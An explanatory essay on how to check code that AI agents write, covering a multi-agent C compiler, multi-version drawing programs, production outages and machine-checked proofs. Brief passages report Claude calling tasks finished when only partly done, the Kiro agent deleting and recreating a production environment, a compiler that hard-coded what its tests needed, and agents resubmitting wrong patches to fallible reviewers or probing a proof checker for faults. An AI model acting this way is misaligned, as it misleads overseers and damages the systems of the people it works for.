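The best-documented project of this kind is a C compiler, because outsiders could examine the result. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its roughly 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under 20,000 dollars. The agents had no internet access, and each chose its own next task, usually the most obvious remaining problem.

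Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because an agent with a poor test solves the wrong problem. At first the agents worked in parallel, each on a different failing test. This failed when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes.

To solve this, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as an oracle. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler handled the rest. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again. If one file in 1,000 is at fault and the agent halves the set of possible files each time, it finds the file in about ten attempts. Different agents could now search different files, but they still had to look for pairs of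 files that worked separately but failed together.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. For the 16-bit code that starts Linux on PC processors, it called GCC because its own output was more than 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Its own tools for the last steps of building a program were still unreliable. Towards the end of the project, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked.

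Few new products have an oracle as good as GCC, because they do something that no existing program does. Fowler relays a similar success, in which a group copied a COBOL compiler in three days and produced 70,000 lines of Rust. He says good regression tests are extremely valuable for such work. Both projects show that agents can rebuild a large, well-tested program, but they are weaker evidence that agents can build one whose correct output nobody has worked out yet.

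### Good with valid programs and poor with invalid ones

Derek Jones, who has written commercial compilers and a detailed book on the C standard, tried the compiler on rarely used parts of the language. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that it coped well with valid programs, including ones with odd rules about where a name applies. But it failed to reject many invalid ones. A structure in C groups several values under one name, and the language does not allow adding two structures:

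```
struct point { int x; int y; } a, b;
int total = a + b;
```

Jones found that Claude's compiler did not detect arithmetic on structures or two conflicting declarations of the same name. A normal compiler stops with an error message in either case. With Claude's compiler, a programmer who makes such a mistake may instead get a program that behaves unpredictably.

The tests help to explain this pattern. Linux, PostgreSQL and the other programs that Carlini used are all valid C, since their developers had already compiled them with other compilers. Compiling them shows whether the new compiler translates valid code correctly, but a compiler that never checks for errors can still pass. People publish a lot of working code and very little that fails to compile, so tests that use valid code are plentiful. An agent that looks for the next failing test will not find one that checks for an error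 message unless somebody has supplied it.

Jones blames the training data, which also consists mostly of code that compiles. Both causes may have contributed. He points out that free tests for the C standard's 80 sets of restrictions could be added to the compiler's test suite. If the agents then wrote the missing checks, that would suggest the lack of tests was the more important cause.

Jones also found code for an optimisation that avoids calculating the same thing twice, but the optimisation did not happen in his small tests. Programs still gave the right answers, so ordinary tests would still pass. Jones (2026) told the system-safety mailing list, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, that discovering this takes a very different kind of test. A person reading the code might also have missed the problem, because the code appeared to do the job.

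Claude's compiler also mistranslates some valid programs. Regehr (2026) cites a fuzzing test in which it mistranslated 14 of 101 random C programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr considers the compiler more sophisticated than a student project but far below established compilers. The contrast with the 99% pass rate is understandable, because the agents had repaired the compiler until it passed those test suites, while the random programs were new to it. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises a review by the compiler designer Chris Lattner, similarly reports that the compiler did not process real system header files and instead had the contents its tests needed hard-coded.

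Carlini calls the compiler a test of what models can barely do and does not recommend it as a replacement for GCC. He used to break into companies' software to test its security, and he worries about programmers releasing code they have never verified. Much stronger models have appeared since February 2026, so a new attempt would probably produce a better compiler, but somebody would still have to decide which invalid programs the compiler must reject.

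### Five drawing programs from one specification

The project that started the mailing-list discussion in June 2026 tried another way of checking code that one person could hardly read. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, describes a drawing application that he built with Claude in five versions: Rust, Swift, OCaml, Python and a simpler one for web browsers. The work took an estimated 120 to 160 hours over seven weeks of evenings. The five versions total about 300,000 lines of code, so reading all of it in that time would have meant reading around 2,000 lines an hour and doing nothing else. Hickey did inspect some changes, because Claude sometimes called a task finished when it was only partly done.

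All five versions follow one specification of about 23,000 lines, which the programs read directly to build their menus, panels and tools. They also use the same interpreter or translations of it. Because the versions are far from independent, Hickey uses them to find disagreements rather than to take a majority vote. About 4,600 automated tests cover them, but he made many of the comparisons by hand, going through numbered lists of actions in each version. These manual comparisons took more of his remaining time than anything else.

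The comparisons mostly exposed gaps in the specification. In one case, a user dragged a green colour's saturation down to zero, which makes it grey, and then back up. Two versions returned to green, and two turned red because they had replaced grey's missing hue with zero. Hickey then added a rule that the program must remember the hue.

A related fault shows why voting would have been risky. In the colour system that printers use, raising the black ink to 100% makes any colour black. Three of the four full versions then discarded the other ink values, so lowering the black did not bring the colour back. A majority vote would have rejected the only correct version. Hickey concludes that the second version reveals most gaps and the third most of the rest, but comparing two versions would have exposed this fault in only three of the six possible pairs. In the other three, both versions were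 wrong in the same way.

If all the versions had left out the inks, comparing them would not have revealed the omission. Kamba and Sannai (2026) make this point in *SPECA* about the Ethereum blockchain, which runs on several separately developed programs that follow one specification. They use a model to turn the specification into a checklist and examine each program against it.

Jones had opened the mailing-list discussion by arguing that when code is easy to produce, the problem of correctness shifts from the code to the specification. Another member replied that the problem had always been in the specification, since code can only be correct relative to one. Jones answered that it had been in both, and that mistakes in turning specifications into code will matter much less if models keep improving. But a specification can also be too long to check easily. At 200 lines an hour, reading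 Hickey's specification would take about 115 hours, nearly as long as he spent on the whole project.

### Failures in production

In one documented case from 2025, the company Sketch had an outage after a model moved a block of code from one file to another and changed a `break` to a `continue`. In a loop, `break` stops the repetition and `continue` starts the next round. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) reports that the change turned error logging into an infinite loop, which crashed the system. The faulty line ran only after something else had gone wrong, and tests often neglect such cases. Reviewers can also miss this kind of error, because one changed word is hard to spot in a large block that is supposed to be identical.

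Another case involved an agent's action rather than faulty code it had written. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, quotes the Financial Times on a 13-hour interruption to a cost calculator at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. Engineers had let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the calculator's environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions and called it user error. The newsletter also holds the engineers responsible. The permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Testing the calculator's code would not have prevented the interruption, but limiting what Kiro could delete would have.

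People have also suspected AI in outages whose published cause was something else. A much larger failure at AWS in October 2025 began when two automated processes interfered with each other and erased a service's internet address. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, notes that Amazon's published explanation describes a defect in automation, not AI-written code. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, attributes the outages of November 2026 to software and networks that people had designed, reviewed and tested in the old way.

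Single incidents show how AI-written code can fail, but not how often. Surveys appear to measure the frequency. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report in which four in five organisations said AI code had caused them outages. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites a survey of 200 engineering leaders by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. In that survey, 94% rated AI-written code better than human code at the time of review, and 78% reported more incidents traceable to AI-written code.

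These percentages could be high even if AI-written code were as reliable as people's. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a year, AI writes half of them, and one change in 1,000 causes an outage, whoever wrote it. The company can expect five outages from AI-written changes and has a 99% chance of at least one. Almost every such company would truthfully say that AI code had caused an outage, and the percentage would rise as AI wrote more of the code. To find out whether unread AI code fails more often, companies would have to record who wrote and who read each change, and follow it until it failed or somebody replaced it. As paddo points out, the New Relic survey does not connect reviewed changes with their later failures.

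## What proofs add and what they leave to testing

A model that tests or reviews code can repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote it. A formal proof avoids part of this problem because a small program checks every step the same way, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

### Why the author of a proof can be unreliable

Programmers write such proofs in proof assistants like Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). They state a property of some code in a formal language and write an argument that the code has it. A part of the assistant called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. In an interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, points out that Lean is a big program but that anyone relying on a proved result needs to trust only the kernel. They can also export the proof and run other checkers on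 it, two of which come with proofs of their own correctness.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because, if a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Repeated attempts are risky when the check is fallible. Suppose an agent resubmits a wrong patch in slightly different forms to a reviewer that accepts 45% of wrong patches, as Claude Opus 5.5 did at high effort. If the verdicts are independent, the probability that at least one of four attempts gets through is 1 − 0.55⁴, or 91%. A sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof, however many variants the agent submits. It also rejects an invalid proof when ten models make the same error, so correlated mistakes of this kind only waste computing time.

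The checker has to be sound, and a model that searches long enough might find a fault in it. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind. Running several separately written checkers reduces the risk, though Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to checkers too.

### Mistakes that survive the check

A checked proof shows that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. The proof checker cannot detect errors in these, so mistakes can survive in the specification, the description of the machine, and the assumptions about the program's surroundings.

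If the specification of a sorting function requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before, a function that always returns an empty list meets it, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an error that is harder to spot. A model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

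The midpoint calculation shows how a wrong description of the machine gets through. This Lean theorem states that the result lies between the two positions:

```
theorem midpoint_ok (low high : Nat) (h : low ≤ high) :
    low ≤ (low + high) / 2 ∧ (low + high) / 2 ≤ high
```

Lean's type `Nat` has no largest value, so the theorem is true and has a short proof. The theorem does not cover a Java `int`, which can overflow. If ten models all used `Nat`, they would all prove the faulty line correct.

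A proof can depend on many assumptions about its surroundings. The Ethereum Foundation listed the assumptions behind one published proof about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly on a processor of the open RISC-V design. They include the kernel, the proof authors' own translation of the official RISC-V description, the consistency of memory, and the contents of certain lookup tables.

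AI models often make mistakes when writing specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, cite an agent that got 89.5% of a set of advanced mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% of the set had the intended meaning, so nearly a third of those that compiled were wrong. In another study, AI-written specifications of programs accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of such failures. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced a well-known paper's description of the general method. The result passed every formal check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

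Keles adds that a reader can judge a bug report much more easily than a claim of proof, because a single mistake in the definitions can undo a proof. Readers used to rely on peer review and researchers' reputations to rule out trivial theorems, but that is much harder now that AI produces so many proofs.

### What testers found in proved software

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang and colleagues, 2011) is an early comparison of proved and unproved code. Over three years, Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

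One of those compilers was CompCert, most of which has a proof in Rocq that the compiled program behaves as the C program should. The proof shows that each language construct translates correctly, then extends this to whole programs by induction on their structure. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the parts that the proof did not cover, such as the code that first reads the C program. They spent about six years of processor time looking for mistranslations in the proved core and found none.

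Testing found a mistake in what CompCert's proof assumed about the PowerPC processor. The compiler sometimes generated an instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof didn't rule this out because its description of the processor left out the limit. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction.

CompCert performs fewer optimisations than compilers such as GCC, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. But this does not easily explain why its bugs were in the unproved parts. In a similar test, the C compiler that Claude's agents wrote without proofs mistranslated some of the random programs.

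In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three proved systems that keep shared data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, none in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The proofs had removed one source of failures, but some of the remaining bugs made servers crash or return wrong results.

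*Lean proved this program was correct* describes a newer case, so its title needs some qualification.

The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports 105 million test runs of a file-compression program with proofs in Lean. The program's own code produced no memory errors. Both bugs found were outside what the proofs cover, and one was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

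### Proofs about 123 existing libraries

Proofs long took so much work that only a few important programs had them. The proofs for the CompCert compiler have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the developers of Dafny, a language for verified programs. The operating-system kernel seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of C, but its proof took experts years.

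AI has removed much of this labour. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes how Paraskevopoulou guided Claude Code through a substantial proof about one stage of a compiler without writing any of it. Experts had needed several months for a closely related stage, but Claude had their finished proof as a template, so the comparison overstates the saving.

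Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a far larger project with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. Each library already had fuzz targets, which the researchers automatically converted into formal specifications.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

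The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need 900,000 hours to read all the proofs, but Rocq checks them, so people can concentrate on the specifications and the description of the machine.

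While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One was a memory overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, and others were logic errors. Attempting a proof is a good way to find such bugs because the proof gets stuck wherever some input, however rare, could break the rule being proved.

OpenNET reports that the proofs do not cover problems with threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), with libraries that a program loads while running, or with malfunctioning hardware. The proofs also cover only 239 entry points, so they do not apply to a program that calls the same library in another way.

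The proofs cover RISC-V code linked with musl, a small version of the standard C library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's statement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with another version, glibc. The copy on an ordinary laptop therefore consists of different instructions, which the proofs don't cover. They are still good evidence about that copy, since most memory errors in the source code would appear on both processors.

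Proofs are harder for x86 than for RISC-V. musl's routine for comparing two texts has 14 instructions with four jumps on RISC-V, while the glibc routine used on Leip's machine has 316 instructions with 45 jumps. Even so, the security firms Zellic and V12 started work in mid-September 2026 and by 30 October had a proof that covers complete runs of one x86 program. The proof assumes that the program runs on a particular processor, that every request for memory succeeds, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

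### No crashes and right answers

A decompression program that returns an empty file for every input would pass the no-crash proof, because it never touches memory it should not, but it would be useless. Memory safety concerns only what a program must not do, and this is nearly the same for all programs, so researchers can generate its specification automatically, but a specification of the right answer has to be different for each program.

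For compression, a stronger specification requires that compressing and then decompressing a file return the original. Two programs that simply copy their input also meet this specification, but neither could read a file compressed by other software. Only a specification of the file format rules them out. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for its file format, which is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes.

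Attackers often exploit memory errors, so removing them from a library that reads strangers' files is valuable in itself. But a payroll program with no memory errors can still deduct the wrong tax. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

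### Programs without a specification worth proving

Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. An engine has a simple, well-defined job, while a seat's design depends on guidelines, taste and what customers ask for, and can't be checked against a formula. A team can prove particular facts about an interface, such as that the delete button always requires confirmation. But nobody has a definition of correctness for a whole interface, so a team can't prove that the whole interface is correct.

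Business software often has the opposite problem, because its rules are exact but there are far too many of them. A formal specification of an insurance company's tariffs might be as long as the program that calculates them and contain as many mistakes. Proving that the two agree would then be like comparing two versions written by the same team. Hickey, for example, found many gaps in the drawing programs' specification only by running the programs.

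Some programs already have a specification, such as the published standards for compilers, compression and encryption. When a team translates a program into another language or makes it faster, the old program defines the right answers. Theorem's *lf-lean* relies on this to generate specifications automatically for translations from Rocq to Lean. It also suggests that many new features are largely rearrangements of existing ones, so their specifications could follow from those of the existing features. But a translation proved to match the old program also reproduces any faults in it.

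Tests may be enough for a translation where less is at stake. Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus's company, rewrote some C code from an operating-system kernel in Rust and ran both versions on the same generated inputs. After one correction, the two versions agreed on all 54,019 runs. By the 3/n rule, they probably disagree on fewer than one in 18,000 inputs of the kind the fuzzer generated. A disagreement during the work also revealed a defect in the C code, which multiplied a picture's width, height and colour depth in 32 bits and could overflow, much like the midpoint calculation.

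### Testing what the proof takes for granted

A proof depends on its specification, so people can test the specification before proving anything. For sorting, they could give it the input 3, 1, 2 and check that it accepts the output 1, 2, 3 and rejects both the list 1, 2 and the empty list. The weak specification above accepts all three outputs, so this test shows in seconds that a requirement is missing. The wrong outputs matter most, because a specification that accepts every output would pass any test that used only correct ones.

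Running a formal description against the real system tests the description on a larger scale. As part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the standard interpreter's behaviour. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET reports that the remaining differences, about 850, were known borderline cases. This comparison could have detected errors in the description of Python that the proof could not.

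Category Labs, which is verifying the Monad blockchain, found that a proof about a model of one of its features caught design problems but could miss places where the code differs from the model. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into the proof assistant mechanically instead of letting a language model interpret it. They also suggest running the program and its model on the same inputs, which catches some errors with little effort but does not prove that the two agree.

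Vaughan (2026) describes a sequence of checks for security software written by AI under a human supervisor who wrote none of the code or proofs. A prover first checks the code against its formal specification. The code must then reproduce published correct outputs, exchange data with established programs such as OpenSSL, and pass timing tests. Timing matters because an encryption program can give the right result and still reveal a secret through how long it takes, which a specification of results alone does not cover. Finally, a person compares the specification with the published standard.

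Few teams will do all this for a whole product. Category Labs started with the parts it considered riskiest. A web shop could likewise prove that the code that moves money is correct, and use tests for the pages that show the amounts.

A proof also makes later operating experience more informative. Suppose a small component has a proof, and its specification, the description of the machine and the assumptions about its surroundings each have at most a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake. There is then at least a 97% chance that the component is perfect, in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. By Strigini and Povyakalo's formula, after any period without failures, there is at least a 99% chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures.

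The 1% figures are judgements, and the main way to support them is to test the specification and the assumptions. They also hold only if the unproved code around the component cannot overwrite its memory or pass it data that the specification rules out. Many of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were at this boundary between proved and unproved code, so it needs more testing than its size alone would suggest.
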